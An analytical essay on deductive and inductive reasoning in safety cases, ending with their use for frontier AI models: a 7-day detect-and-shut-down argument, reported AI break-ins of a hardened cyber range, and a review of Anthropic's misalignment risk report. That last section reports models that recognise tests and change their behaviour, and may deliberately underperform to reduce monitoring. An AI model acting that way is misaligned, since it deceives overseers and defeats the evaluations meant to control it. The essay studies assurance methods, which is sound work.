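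Degrees of support are harder to translate into deductive form. Suppose a reviewer discovers that the hazard analysis took two days instead of the planned five. This makes the list of hazards less trustworthy, but perhaps not enough to reject it. In Toulmin's form, the author can change "very probably" to "probably". A side-claim that the team spent enough time is either true or false, so a small change in the time may make no difference or may make the whole argument fail. The author could instead claim that the probability of a missed hazard is at most 5%, and include this figure in the conclusion. This preserves the degree of support only if someone can justify the figure.

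Reasons that add up cause a similar difficulty. Suppose there are three reasons to think that a plant's hazard list is complete. A second team found nothing new, a plant of the same design has run for twenty years without any unexpected hazards, and the list covers everything on the regulator's checklist. Together they are convincing, and any two would have satisfied the reviewers. If the author makes each reason a premise, the argument will appear to need all three. "At least two of these three are true" is a better premise, but it treats the reasons as equally strong, and it still doesn't guarantee that the list is complete.

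Rushby can handle this case by treating the three reasons as evidence, which he allows to accumulate. The reviewers then weigh the reasons together and decide whether to accept the claim that the list is complete, just as they would if the engineer had used an inductive step. But once Rushby's reviewers accept the claim, it counts as a fact in the steps above it, whether the reasons barely passed the threshold or far exceeded it. With a qualifier, the author could carry that difference up to the conclusion.

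## What experience and experiments show

Rushby expects reviewers to look harder at a step presented as guaranteeing its conclusion, and Hawkins expects developers to find more problems if they list challenges as they write. Experiments could test both predictions, but researchers have mostly studied related questions, such as whether symbolic logic helps and which mistakes occur in real safety cases.

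### Symbols and deduction

In *Formal Assurance Arguments* (2015), Graydon looked for evidence that formal arguments are better than informal ones. Searches of four digital libraries found 72 papers that seemed relevant, 20 of which proposed formalising safety, security or similar arguments. Of these 20, eleven proposed expressing at least part of an argument's content in symbolic logic, and six stated or implied that checking by computer would justify more confidence in the conclusion. None of the 20 offered substantial evidence of a benefit, or even evidence that the errors a computer could catch are common. Graydon credited only Rushby with acknowledging that the benefit was still a hypothesis.

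"Formal" can mean that a notation has strict syntax, that it uses symbols in place of words, or that its steps are deductive. An argument in plain English can be deductive, and Rushby's rule about reasoning steps requires no symbols. In the 2010 and 2013 papers that Graydon surveyed, Rushby went further and proposed that computers check as much of the argument as possible. Most of Graydon's criticism concerns this proposal.

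A computer can find *formal fallacies*, which are flaws that remain visible when meaningless symbols replace all the terms, such as a conclusion that is also a premise. It can't find a flaw that depends on meaning. For example, Graydon wrote a short program that derives that the Desert Bank is next to a river from the premises that banks are next to rivers and that the Desert Bank is a bank. But the Desert Bank is a financial institution.

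A proof checker would also accept the rule "if the code has been reviewed and has passed its unit tests, it meets its deadlines", because it treats the rule as given. A person checking the same step in plain English would ask whether reviewed and tested code can still miss its deadlines. Plain-language deduction therefore avoids much of Graydon's criticism of symbols, but it depends entirely on people asking such questions. Graydon also doubts that plain-language deduction helps with hazards, because replacing "hazard identification was done adequately" with "all hazards have been identified" would "merely relocate the unavoidable induction".

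Graydon proposed measuring five things:

- how many formal fallacies human reviewers miss, and how much time automatic checking saves them
- how much effort it takes to formalise an argument
- how well managers, engineers and assessors understand a symbolic version compared with a plain one
- how often people make mistakes when filling in argument templates
- whether assessors agree more about when evidence is sufficient

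Testing Rushby's rule on arguments written in plain English would need a different experiment. Researchers could plant gaps in an argument, tell one group of reviewers that every step is meant to be deductive and another that the steps are inductive, and count the gaps and false alarms each group reports. Nobody seems to have published such a trial.

### Mistakes in three real safety cases

Some evidence about which errors people make comes from *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, 2006), which examined three safety cases. The first supported a plan to reduce the vertical distance between aircraft over Europe, and the second supported a radioactive waste store in Swiss clay. The third was a preliminary study for treating European airspace as a single system. Two reviewers read the arguments separately, marked reasoning they considered faulty,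 and then agreed on a joint list of 29 errors in the first case, 2 in the second and 14 in the third.

Greenwell and colleagues did not consider a deductive rule. The last column below sorts their errors by whether someone would notice them when asking if the premises could be true and the claim false:

| Error | Instances | Would this question expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Premises that don't bear on the claim | 16 | Yes |
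| Premises that support a different conclusion | 3 | Yes |
| Generalising from too little | 4 | Yes |
| Assuming that the whole has the properties of its parts | 2 | Yes |
| Leaving out key evidence | 5 | Only if a premise is missing |
| Ambiguous or misleading language | 10 | Not reliably |
| Irrelevant material that distracts the reader | 5 | No |

The question would expose 25 of the 45 errors, but 15 of those 25 repeated a single faulty inference. If that inference is counted once, the figure is 11 out of 31.

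In one faulty step, the claim was that there was enough evidence that the design of the flight crews' training was valid. Three of its four premises were only that somebody had specified parts of the training. Reviewers would reject those three as irrelevant whether they wanted the premises to guarantee the claim or only to support it strongly. Greenwell and colleagues' reviewers found all these errors by looking for familiar fallacies, without requiring the steps to be deductive.

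The two standards are more likely to give different verdicts on an argument about the single European airspace. The argument was that the whole airspace would be safe because each of its regions was. It did not account for what happens when a controller in one region hands an aircraft over to a controller in the next. Someone could reasonably accept the step because they think safe regions make a safe airspace likely. Making the step deductive would require an additional premise about handovers.

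Ambiguous language is harder for Rushby's method, because a step can look valid even when a word changes meaning between premises. He asks reviewers to make a second pass to check that each claim means the same thing wherever it appears. But in the case about vertical distances, each reviewer found two ambiguous or misleading passages, and they weren't the same two.

The reviewers disagreed about other errors too. Only 8 of the 45 errors were marked by both, partly because one reviewer stopped marking the repeated inference after a few instances. Leaving out the 16 errors in that category, one reviewer found 22 and the other 11, with 4 in common. Together they found 29, while the calculation used earlier for two teams of hazard analysts gives an estimate of about 60 errors outside that category. The estimate is very rough because the overlap is so small, but it suggests that two careful readers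 can miss many errors.

Another paper had cited these findings as a reason to formalise safety arguments. As Graydon points out, none of the seven kinds of error is strictly a formal fallacy, so a proof checker wouldn't necessarily have found any of them. The study also can't show how often safety cases rely on false evidence, because the reviewers examined the reasoning and not the systems.

### The Nimrod safety case

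An accident can reveal false premises that reviewers of the argument would not notice. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, XV230, was lost over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led an independent review, concluded that the aircraft would not have been lost if its safety case had been prepared with proper skill and care. Hawkins reports that Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and essentially a paperwork exercise. It was full of errors and missed the key dangers.

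A safety case can miss the key dangers because its list of hazards is incomplete or because its assessment of a listed hazard is wrong. A deductive rule would have required somebody to claim that the list was complete and the assessments correct, but a team treating the job as paperwork could have made that claim and cited the same poor analysis in support. The main fault therefore seems to have been that people did not seriously look for problems, which led to bad evidence. Haddon-Cave's verdict is also consistent with bad inferences, but better inferences from the same analysis would not have revealed the missing dangers.

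His review gives some support to more prescriptive methods, though. He found that the purpose of safety cases was clear but there was little practical guidance on how to construct one. The five kinds of step in Assurance 2.0 are meant to provide such guidance, and the method requires someone to support the claim that the list of hazards is complete. This requirement could have helped if an independent reviewer had insisted on good evidence for the claim.

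Nancy Leveson, a prominent critic of safety cases, thinks that setting out to argue that a system is safe encourages confirmation bias. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, in *Safety Cases*, consider this worry credible, though they reject some other common criticisms, such as those that assume developers always write the case at the end of a project.

A deductive rule works against this bias when people check a step, because they have to imagine an unsafe system that satisfies all the premises. But once they add a premise to exclude that system, they may look only for evidence that the premise is true. Someone still has to look for unlisted hazards and for tests that could have gone wrong.

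### How practitioners gain confidence

Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, interviewed 19 people who had worked on real assurance cases. The interviewees averaged 16 years' experience in assurance, in industries including cars, aviation, defence and nuclear power. All 19 used some form of review, 12 used defeaters and 9 used checklists. Five described a systematic review in which someone considers whether each reasoning step's premises support its conclusion. "Support" could mean that the premises guarantee the conclusion or that they give good reason to believe it, so the interviews don't show which standard these reviewers apply.

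One participant's company had produced a safety case for every release of its product. When its engineers first searched a case for defeaters, or reasons to doubt it, they found about 25 problems they had not seen before, and about 12 were hard to fix. This is one person's recollection, and it doesn't separate the effect of defeaters from that of simply looking again. Still, it suggests that deliberately looking for problems can reveal some that people miss while building a positive argument. Other participants found defeaters useful but did not know when to stop looking for them.

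Participants were less enthusiastic about numerical methods for assessing confidence. Of the 19, 13 had a negative opinion of them, 1 had a positive opinion and 5 had no clear view. Only two had used such a method on a real system. One of them had the positive opinion, and the other's opinion was unclear. At least 12 of the 13 critics had never used one on a real system, so their answers are evidence of distrust more than of bad experience. Some didn't know whether the methods work, and one worried that a regulator told of 86% confidence would ask how anyone had proved it. These reasons are still plausible, and they fit the implausible results that Graydon and Holloway obtained from published methods.

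This gives some support to Rushby's method, which lets people judge evidence without numbers. But the interviews don't suggest that practitioners would find deductive steps easier to adopt. Thirteen interviewees named extra work as a barrier to assessing confidence, and one said that looking at every decomposition in a GSN safety case can become labour-intensive. A reviewer who must decide whether each decomposition guarantees its claim has at least as much work to do.

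The results may not represent the field. Diemert and colleagues recruited participants through their own professional contacts, and 13 of the 19 were in North America. Diemert is also associated with Critical Systems Labs, whose assurance-case software can generate defeaters, so the sample may overrepresent people who use defeaters.

### Objections from language models

A language model might suggest objections, or defeaters, that engineers overlook because they are biased or short of time. *CoDefeater* (Gohar and Lutz, 2024) reported early results on two systems, in which the models found known defeaters and plausible ones that nobody had foreseen.

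Viger (2025), in *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*, describes a larger evaluation. Viger had earlier helped to prove when certain decomposition templates are deductive. This time, the researchers had a model generate 171 defeaters for two industrial assurance cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and one for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator. Three reviewers assessed them, and eight practitioners tried the method while developing assurance cases:

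| Measure | Approximate result |
|---|---|
| Gave specific information about what was wrong, where and why | 52% of generated defeaters |
| Contained mistakes beyond repair, such as being wholly irrelevant | 5% of generated defeaters |
| Practitioners added them to their cases | 32% of generated defeaters |
| Only people found them | 23% of defeaters in the practitioner trial |
| Only the model found them | 30% of defeaters in the practitioner trial |

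The last two rows are the most encouraging because they suggest people and models overlook different things. The practitioners had to read roughly three suggestions for each one they kept. None of the figures shows how many serious objections both the people and the model missed, which a regulator would most like to know.

Some of the generated defeaters pointed to missing premises. One was that the collider's case relied entirely on a monitoring system to detect dangerous losses from the beam, and assumed that the system would always give a timely warning. An author could add that assumption as a premise and look for evidence. The published percentages combine such objections with doubts about evidence, so they don't show how well models can check whether a step is deductive.

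People also disagree about which defeaters are good. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, reanalysed two reviewers' ratings of the same 171 defeaters. The reviewers had given each defeater separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for how well it explained what was wrong, where and why. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree, ranged from −0.02 to 0.44. For the "why" scores on the cruise-control defeaters, the reviewers agreed on 42 out of 75, or 56%, compared with the 57% expected by chance.

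Kappa can be low when most scores are the same, as they were here, because chance agreement is then high. Even so, the percentages of good defeaters could have been quite different with other reviewers. Rohlinger and colleagues trained a program to score defeaters, using those on which both reviewers had agreed. Its average F1 score was 0.84, where 1 would mean no misclassifications. But F1 here measures how well the program matches people's judgements, which are themselves in doubt. Even a well-explained objection may also be wrong.

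*LLMs as Judges* (2025) describes a method in which models score assurance cases on four criteria, including whether the premises together are "convincing enough". Researchers could instead ask a model for a counterexample, a situation in which all the premises are true and the claim is false. The answer might be easier to assess, because an engineer could check whether the situation fits the premises and whether it could happen. One such counterexample would refute a deductive step.

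Graydon and Lehman (2025), in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, reviewed 14 works on using language models to produce or assess assurance arguments, and concluded that none had shown the models to be effective. Six had tested whether models could reproduce arguments or defeaters that people had written. But the examples were small ones from academic papers, and the models might have seen them in training. Language models have improved a great deal since these tests, so the error rates are probably out of date, but the problems with the tests' design remain. Graydon and Lehman also want researchers to compare models with simpler aids, such as a checklist of common defeaters.

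Viger argues that a model's mistakes in listing objections are fairly harmless, because a false objection creates unnecessary doubt rather than unjustified confidence. This holds only if engineers keep looking for objections themselves. If they treat the model's list as complete, any objection it misses may leave them with false confidence. Graydon and Lehman regard the thinking as the hard part, and warn that automation may tempt people to take shortcuts with it.

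In *People struggle to produce good assurance cases… would AI do any better?*, Bloomfield (2025) asks whether people produce good cases because they struggle or despite it. The question matters for deductive steps, which Rushby admits are hard to write. If the benefit comes from having to think of what is missing, an AI model that supplies the missing premise could make the argument valid without improving anyone's understanding of the system.

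### Whether safety cases help at all

Evidence for deductive steps is scarce partly because evidence for safety cases is scarce. Habli and colleagues warn that the field risks "a crisis of legitimacy". All three work on safety cases, so they have no obvious reason to exaggerate. They found very little research on whether the money and effort that go into safety cases would do more good elsewhere. The main study of whether assurance cases work relied on existing literature and interviews, and reports of successful projects are mostly detailed anecdotes. Habli and colleagues add that engineers also lack this kind of evidence for most other safety activities.

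Accidents are rare, and no company is likely to pay for two complete safety cases for the same system just to compare them. Habli and colleagues therefore want researchers to say how a method is supposed to improve safety, and then to test the intermediate steps. They outline, for example, a study of aircraft software that would compare a structured safety case with a hazard log and with the documents that DO-178C requires. Researchers would first check whether engineers better understood how software failures contribute to hazards, and then count safety events over five years of operation.

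They suggest that a more rigorous argument might make little difference for conventional wheel-braking software but reduce accidents and incidents for software that steers a pilotless aircraft on the ground. Too much rigour, for instance from mathematical notation and automation, might even do harm by making communication harder and hiding doubts that are difficult to formalise.

Deductive steps in plain English should cause fewer communication problems, but stating premises as facts could still hide doubts about them. Researchers could test this without waiting for an accident. They could give managers and regulators either a deductive or an inductive version of the same argument, with the same evidence, and ask how likely they think it is that the analysts missed a hazard.

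## Safety cases for AI systems

The companies that build the most capable AI models have begun to adopt safety cases. Anthropic and Google DeepMind include them in their safety policies. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, made them a research topic in 2024 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). A typical top claim is that releasing a model poses no unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. The steps that support such a claim have the same kinds of gap as the hazard argument, but engineers have fewer ways to close them because nobody designed the model's behaviour in detail.

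### Systems without a design to reason from

An engineer who claims that a pump's software never commands an overdose can point to the lines of code that check each dose. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, hold that assurance always needs reasons of this kind, which people can state and verify. A machine-learning system doesn't provide such reasons. During training, a program adjusts millions or billions of numerical weights until the system does well on a set of examples. Its developers hope it will also do well on similar cases, but they have no strong way to guarantee it. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that researchers have linked some learned concepts to groups of artificial neurons, but in 2025 they thought this was still some way from the understanding that assurance needs.

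Testing can't replace the missing reasons in an assurance argument when failures have to be very rare. If all we know about a system is that it has run for n hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another n hours without failing is only about 50%. To support a failure rate of one in a billion hours by testing alone, engineers would have to test for about 115,000 years, or for more than a century with a thousand copies. Aircraft manufacturers can rely on a much shorter record of safe operation because they also examine the design, which gives them confidence that the software has no faults. Developers of a learned system can't claim that initial confidence because they have no comparable design to examine.

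General-purpose models add a second difficulty, since their developers don't know what people will use them for. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, report that no accident to a modern aircraft has come from software that failed to meet its specification. The accidents came from safety requirements that overlooked something, as when the designers of the Boeing 737 MAX did not deal with the failure of a single sensor. AI developers lack aviation's ability to ensure that software meets its specification, and not knowing how a model will be used makes it harder for them to write complete safety requirements.

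Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that random tests and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) give "very low confidence". They still expect the steps of an AI safety case to be deductive, because otherwise there is a "gap" in the reasoning. They say the field doesn't yet have the theories it needs to get from test results to useful claims about behaviour.

A good theory can strengthen a safety argument. For example, some people fear that a civil nuclear reactor could explode like a bomb. Engineers could calculate that an accident is very unlikely to bring the fuel into a dangerous arrangement, but it is much more convincing to show that the core doesn't contain enough fissile material. AI developers make a similar case in an *inability argument*, where they argue that a model can't cause a certain harm because it lacks the ability. However, nobody can measure an ability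 as directly as a quantity of uranium. Developers infer its absence from failed tests, and a model may fail because it had too little time, poor tools or a badly worded instruction. Failed tests therefore can't prove that a model lacks an ability, however many there are, though one success would prove that it has it.

Both kinds of argument are harder to write for AI systems. A deductivist can state as a premise that the model lacks a given ability, but most of the support for that premise will be a generalisation from tests. Someone who accepts inductive steps has to judge how strong that generalisation is. A company could judge the reliability of its hazard analyses by counting the hazards they missed in 200 earlier cases, but a new AI model may differ so much from its predecessors that their record is weak evidence about it.

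Bloomfield and Rushby's own remedy is to avoid premises about the AI wherever possible. Suppose an AI system flies a drone that is safe as long as it stays within an area. A conventional navigation system can check the drone's position, and a conventional guidance system can take over if it strays. If both work, the drone stays inside the area whatever the AI does, so the argument can be deductive without a premise about the AI's behaviour.

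Checking the AI is much harder in a self-driving car, because the device that checks it also has to recognise what is on the road, and usually needs machine learning to do so. In the six seconds before an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, its system variously classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and never correctly predicted her path. A language model that writes software or answers letters is even harder to check. *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) acknowledges that even specifying correct behaviour for such a system is not easy.

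### Seven days to take a model offline

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to part of an inability argument about cyberattacks. It starts from a template by AISI researchers, which divides the top claim into two subclaims. The first is that the model wouldn't help attackers carry out conventional cyberattacks in any realistic setting, even without safeguards. The second is that it poses no risk of novel cyberattacks. Since nobody can test a model for attacks that nobody has thought of, the template relies on monitoring after release to support the second subclaim.

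Barrett and colleagues expanded this into a hypothetical argument that the developer would detect a new type of attack and take the AI offline within 7 days. It has three subclaims, to which they gave probabilities purely for illustration:

| Subclaim | Time allowed | Probability, given its evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects every novel cyberattack | 1 day | 60% |
| The developer updates the safety case after the detection | 5 days | 90% |
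| The developer takes the AI offline after the top-level claim becomes false | 1 day | 80% |

The times add up to 7 days, but the developer could meet all three limits and still be late, for example if nobody starts updating the safety case until two days after the detection. Barrett and colleagues therefore add a side-claim that the three activities follow one another without delay, which has the same function as the premise about handing over data in the 10-millisecond example. They consider the step deductively valid with this side-claim.

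The argument still has a gap. Suppose monitoring detects an attack on the first day, and on the sixth day the team finishes updating the safety case but wrongly concludes that the AI played no part. Nobody then has a reason to take the AI offline. The third subclaim rules this out only if its one-day limit starts when the top-level claim becomes false, whether or not anyone has noticed. No shutdown procedure could meet that limit. If the limit starts when people find the claim to be false, the argument also needs the premise that the update reaches the right conclusion. As in Rushby's three-hazard example, people trying to write a deductive step left something out.

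The subclaims also need strong evidence. For the third subclaim, Barrett and colleagues imagine a successful test of the emergency procedure, with a side-claim that the test was realistic. They then add the defeater that staff may not follow the procedure under pressure. They think an objection to the first subclaim would probably succeed too, because attackers try to avoid detection and sometimes exploit a vulnerability for a long time before anyone notices.

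If engineers want to tolerate that objection as a residual doubt, Assurance 2.0 requires them to assess the risk, which would mean estimating how much harm an unknown type of attack could do before anyone detected it. But the template relied on monitoring because nobody could foresee such attacks. Barrett and colleagues expect this problem to recur in other AI safety cases and suggest putting more emphasis on showing that society could recover from an attack.

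### From past losses to future ones

A 7-day limit is reassuring only if an attack can't do too much damage in that time. Another branch of the argument starts from the claim that no novel attack in the past caused losses of more than $1 billion in the 7 days after its detection, and concludes that a novel attack using AI will not cause more than $1 billion of harm over 7 days. Barrett and colleagues treat this inference as a substitution step, justified by a side-claim that refers to a theory outside the argument.

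For the step to be deductive, the side-claim must be something like "a novel attack using AI will do no more damage in a week than the worst novel attack so far". Accepting this means generalising from the past to the future, and from human attackers to attackers with AI. The step is then valid, but the generalisation is inside the side-claim, much as the doubt about missed hazards moved into the claim that the list was complete. This side-claim is also harder to support than one about hazard lists, because there are few or no earlier cases to count.

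Writing out the claims does reveal another mistake. The claim about past losses counts only from when someone detects the attack, whereas the claim about going offline allows up to a day *before* detection. An attack that spread unnoticed for months could have done most of its damage in that time and still count as a loss of less than $1 billion. Reviewers ought to catch this in Rushby's second pass, when they check that each claim has the same meaning throughout the argument. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that the fragment considers only financial harm.

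### The confidence that seven components need

Barrett and colleagues also calculated how confident people would have to be in the parts of the 7-day argument. It has seven components: the support that the evidence gives to each of the three subclaims, a side-claim for each of those evidential steps, and the side-claim about delays. With their illustrative figures, the product of the probabilities was about 20%, and the sum of the doubts was over 100%, so it guaranteed nothing. They then supposed that people hold every component with the same confidence p and want 95% for the conclusion:

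- Sum of doubts: 7p − 6 = 0.95, so p ≈ 99.29%
- Product: p⁷ = 0.95, so p ≈ 99.27%

For the conclusion to reach 95% confidence, each of the fragment's seven components needs about 99.3%. If a complete safety case consisted of ten such fragments and needed all of them, each of the 70 components would need about 99.93%. Barrett and colleagues add that even 95% may be too low for a conclusion about very serious harm.

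One attempt to estimate some of the doubts used a version of the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers and then revise their own. The 50 experts were copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small, now old OpenAI model, with roles such as economist or policy analyst. The panel gave a 67% probability to the objection that developers have incentives not to shut a system down, and 69% to the objection that serious attacks may stay undisclosed. Both figures are far above the 0.7% doubt that a component at 99.3% confidence allows.

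Barrett and colleagues repeated the procedure and got similar estimates, which they count in its favour. But copies of one model may all make the same mistake, so their agreement is weak evidence that the estimates are right. In a trial on 100 general forecasting questions, the panel's probabilities were better calibrated than those of Metaculus, an online forecasting community. This is more relevant evidence, although few of those questions can have resembled judging whether executives would follow an emergency procedure.

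Barrett and colleagues warn that the 99.3% figure depends on the shape of the argument. It assumes that the conclusion needs every component and that the components are independent. But the same budget and staff might affect all three activities. A case could do better with several different lines of argument for one claim, or with a claim that states a probability. (Barrett and colleagues say the sum of doubts also requires independence, but it doesn't.)

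The calculation is too pessimistic, because a quick update of the safety case would leave more time for taking the AI offline. For example, the developer could take two days to detect an attack and two to update the case, and still take the AI offline within the week. Meeting all three time limits is sufficient for the conclusion but not necessary, so the conclusion can be more probable than the product of their probabilities suggests.

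### Two versions of deductivism

Barrett and colleagues present their method as natural language deductivism, but define it more loosely than Bloomfield and Rushby do. Barrett and colleagues consider a safety case sound if all its deductive steps are valid and all its inductive steps pass a threshold of credibility. An author could then leave the step from past to future losses inductive if reviewers found it credible enough. Bloomfield and Rushby apply the threshold only to evidence and want the reasoning steps to be deductive, which they note can require the author to find more evidence.

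Later in the same paper, Barrett and colleagues restate their definition to match the stricter one, requiring all sub-arguments to be valid and applying the threshold to claims that rest directly on evidence. Under the looser version, the reviewer decides whether past losses are a good guide to future ones. Under the stricter version, the author must assert that future attacks will be no worse than past ones, and the reviewer decides whether that assertion is well enough supported. This gives the reviewer a more specific question to answer, but no additional evidence.

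### How a premise expires

The template describes the AI models of 2024 and early 2025, when it was reasonable to doubt that they could help a skilled attacker much. Its evidence includes the model scoring no higher than an apprentice-level baseline on a set of software vulnerability tests.

On 1 December 2026, AISI reported that two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. AISI had spent five months building the network and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it could finish. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Earlier in the year, AISI had reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete one of its previous simulated attacks,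 though it did so in only 3 of 10 attempts.

Zero Energy had no deliberately planted way in. The models were told only to gain control of the Windows systems in the research part of the network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes how they formed and tested hypotheses, built their own tools and devised new techniques. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

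These results bear on both subclaims of the inability argument. The first is that the model would not help attackers in any realistic setting, even without safeguards. AISI tested the models without their safeguards, so pointing to OpenAI's protections does not rebut the result. But AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, and the setting was not fully realistic. No security team was watching the network, a Windows feature that protects login credentials was off, and the network had none of the cloud services that most organisations use. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur quotes AISI's explanation that a setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the test does not prove AI can reliably break into any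 hardened organisation.

The first subclaim could therefore still be true of these models. But an inability argument has to show that the model *lacks* the ability, and a test that the model passed doesn't show this just because no security team was present. While Astra was still in development, OpenAI had similarly said that it could not rule out its "Critical" level of cyber capability, which includes planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from only a high-level goal. The evidence can thus stop supporting a premise of a safety case before anyone has shown the premise to be false.

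The second subclaim, that the model poses no risk of novel attacks, is harder to defend, since AISI watched the models invent techniques. The side-claim about losses is also much less plausible than it was. At the median speed, one copy of GPT-6.2 Astra could complete about ten such break-ins within the 7 days, and a thousand runs would cost about $168,000. This isn't a forecast, because many real networks have people defending them. But past attackers needed skilled people, who were scarce, so the losses from those attacks are a poor guide to what cheap copies of a model that can run continuously could do.

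The deductive steps are still valid, but "the AI system lacks the ability" is a claim about a particular model, with particular tools, at a particular time. A new model needs a new claim, and an existing model may need one too. AISI noted that better software around the model, a bigger budget or a person guiding it could all improve the results, so an unchanged model could become more dangerous as people learn to use it better.

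An author can prepare for a premise that may later fail by stating in it the model, the tools and the date of the tests, and by naming events that require new tests. This works equally well in an inductive argument, where "unless someone develops better tools" can be listed as an exception. The advantage of the deductive version is that everyone can see which claims lose their support when the premise fails. In both versions, someone has to keep checking whether the premise still holds. The National Cyber Security Centre has advised organisations to treat any analysis of their cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as out of date.

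AISI's mistaken prediction also suggests that the strength of an inductive step is hard to estimate. The people who built Zero Energy knew more than almost anyone about how earlier models had performed, yet their prediction proved wrong within the year.

### Arguments about the whole system

The inability argument is mainly about the model, but engineers from the safety-case tradition object that a model causes harm only as part of a larger system. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, point out that a model with knowledge of biological weapons does no harm until somebody has the intention and the resources to use it. They propose an argument that is balanced, integrated and grounded (BIG). It should weigh safety against values such as fairness and privacy, connect technical claims with social ones, and build on established methods such as hazard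 analysis.

They draw the argument in GSN, with four main parts:

- an ethical argument about who bears the risks and whether the trade-offs are acceptable
- an argument that the wider system, such as a vehicle or a hospital procedure, is safe
- an argument about any model trained for one specific purpose
- an argument about any general-purpose model

This structure mostly determines what a safety case should be about. GSN leaves open whether the four parts together guarantee the top claim or only support it, and a deductivist reviewer would look for problems where the parts meet. Habli and colleagues give the example of an AI system that recommends treatment for sepsis. Doctors need to know that it won't unnecessarily recommend a drug that raises blood pressure to a patient whose blood pressure is already high. This clinical claim depends on a technical one, that the training penalised the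 model for such recommendations. Habli and colleagues are right that the two belong in one argument, but the technical claim doesn't guarantee the clinical one, because a model can still do things that its training penalised.

Balancing values is also hard to express as a deductive step. The subclaims of such a step form a conjunction, so all of them must be true, whereas in a trade-off a gain in safety may make up for some loss of privacy. An author could deal with this by claiming that the people affected, or their representatives, have understood and accepted the trade-off. The ethical part of the BIG argument already calls for such a justification, so making that step deductive would not require abandoning the approach.

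The context in which a model is used matters more as models improve. If a model can't carry out an attack, it matters little who uses it or how good the defences are. Once it can, the safety case needs premises about access to the model, its users' intentions and the state of the networks they might attack. AISI's list of reservations about its own test is a useful starting point for those premises.

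Feakins and colleagues criticise recent AI safety cases more directly. They single out AISI's template because it supports the claim about novel attacks with evidence but no argument. This is like attaching a hazard analysis directly to the claim that a plant is safe, a shortcut that a deductivist would also criticise. The fragment by Barrett and colleagues partly repairs the template by supplying the intermediate claims, and this exposed its weaknesses.

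Feakins and colleagues are further from Rushby on two other matters. They oppose turning successful safety arguments into fixed standards, because a safety case has to suit its context and change over time, while Bloomfield and Rushby want standards bodies to publish theories for others to reuse. They also oppose writing a separate safety case for one stage of development, such as the initial training, because the stages affect each other, whereas Rushby's method relies on checking an argument in pieces. The two positions are compatible if someone identifies how the stages interact and the pieces include claims about those interactions.

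Their main complaint is that AI developers finish a model, test it, and argue that it is safe because they found nothing wrong. In aviation, they say, an engine is safe because its engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and tests such as firing birds into it are only part of the evidence. They want AI safety cases to begin before training and to include decisions such as changing training to limit what a model knows about weapons.

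Evidence of this kind would strengthen a safety case, but Bloomfield and Rushby argue that nobody can explain a model's behaviour in as much detail as an engineer can explain why a stronger blade survives a bird strike. Leaving weapons research out of the training data is probably the closest equivalent to leaving fissile material out of a reactor. Even so, a capable model might work out the missing information from the chemistry and biology it did learn. The step from leaving the information out to concluding that the model can't produce it is therefore still inductive, and the developers would still have to test the model.

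### Anthropic's risk report under review

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic made an argument of this kind about its own models. It argued that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which models pursue goals their developers did not intend. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed the argument in its October 2026 *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, but it had serious criticisms of Anthropic's argument.

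METR agreed with the conclusion mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. When an author offers several reasons for one conclusion, readers can easily miss that it depends mostly on one of them. A deductive step would have helped here, because it requires the author to say which premises are enough to establish the conclusion. If METR is right, the essential premise is that the models cannot yet cause a catastrophe by acting on unintended goals. That premise can stop being true in the same way as the claims about cyberattacks.

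METR also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR was criticizing the evidence, so putting the argument in deductive form would not have resolved the criticism.

METR questioned whether Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. This doubt is partly about the evidence and partly about an unstated premise. A good result establishes that the risk is low only if a higher risk would have shown up. In a deductive argument, Anthropic would have had to state and support this premise. The reactor argument that Cassano and Maibaum examined depended on the same kind of premise.

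Anthropic had already published some reasons for doubt, so a deductive version of the argument would not have uncovered them. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that the company found models that recognised when they were being tested and changed their behaviour. Anthropic said that models may do this more consistently than researchers believe, and that a model might deliberately underperform to reduce the monitoring it faces. A deductive version would, however, have made it harder to acknowledge this doubt and still draw the conclusion, because in Assurance 2.0 an unanswered objection leaves the top claim unsupported.

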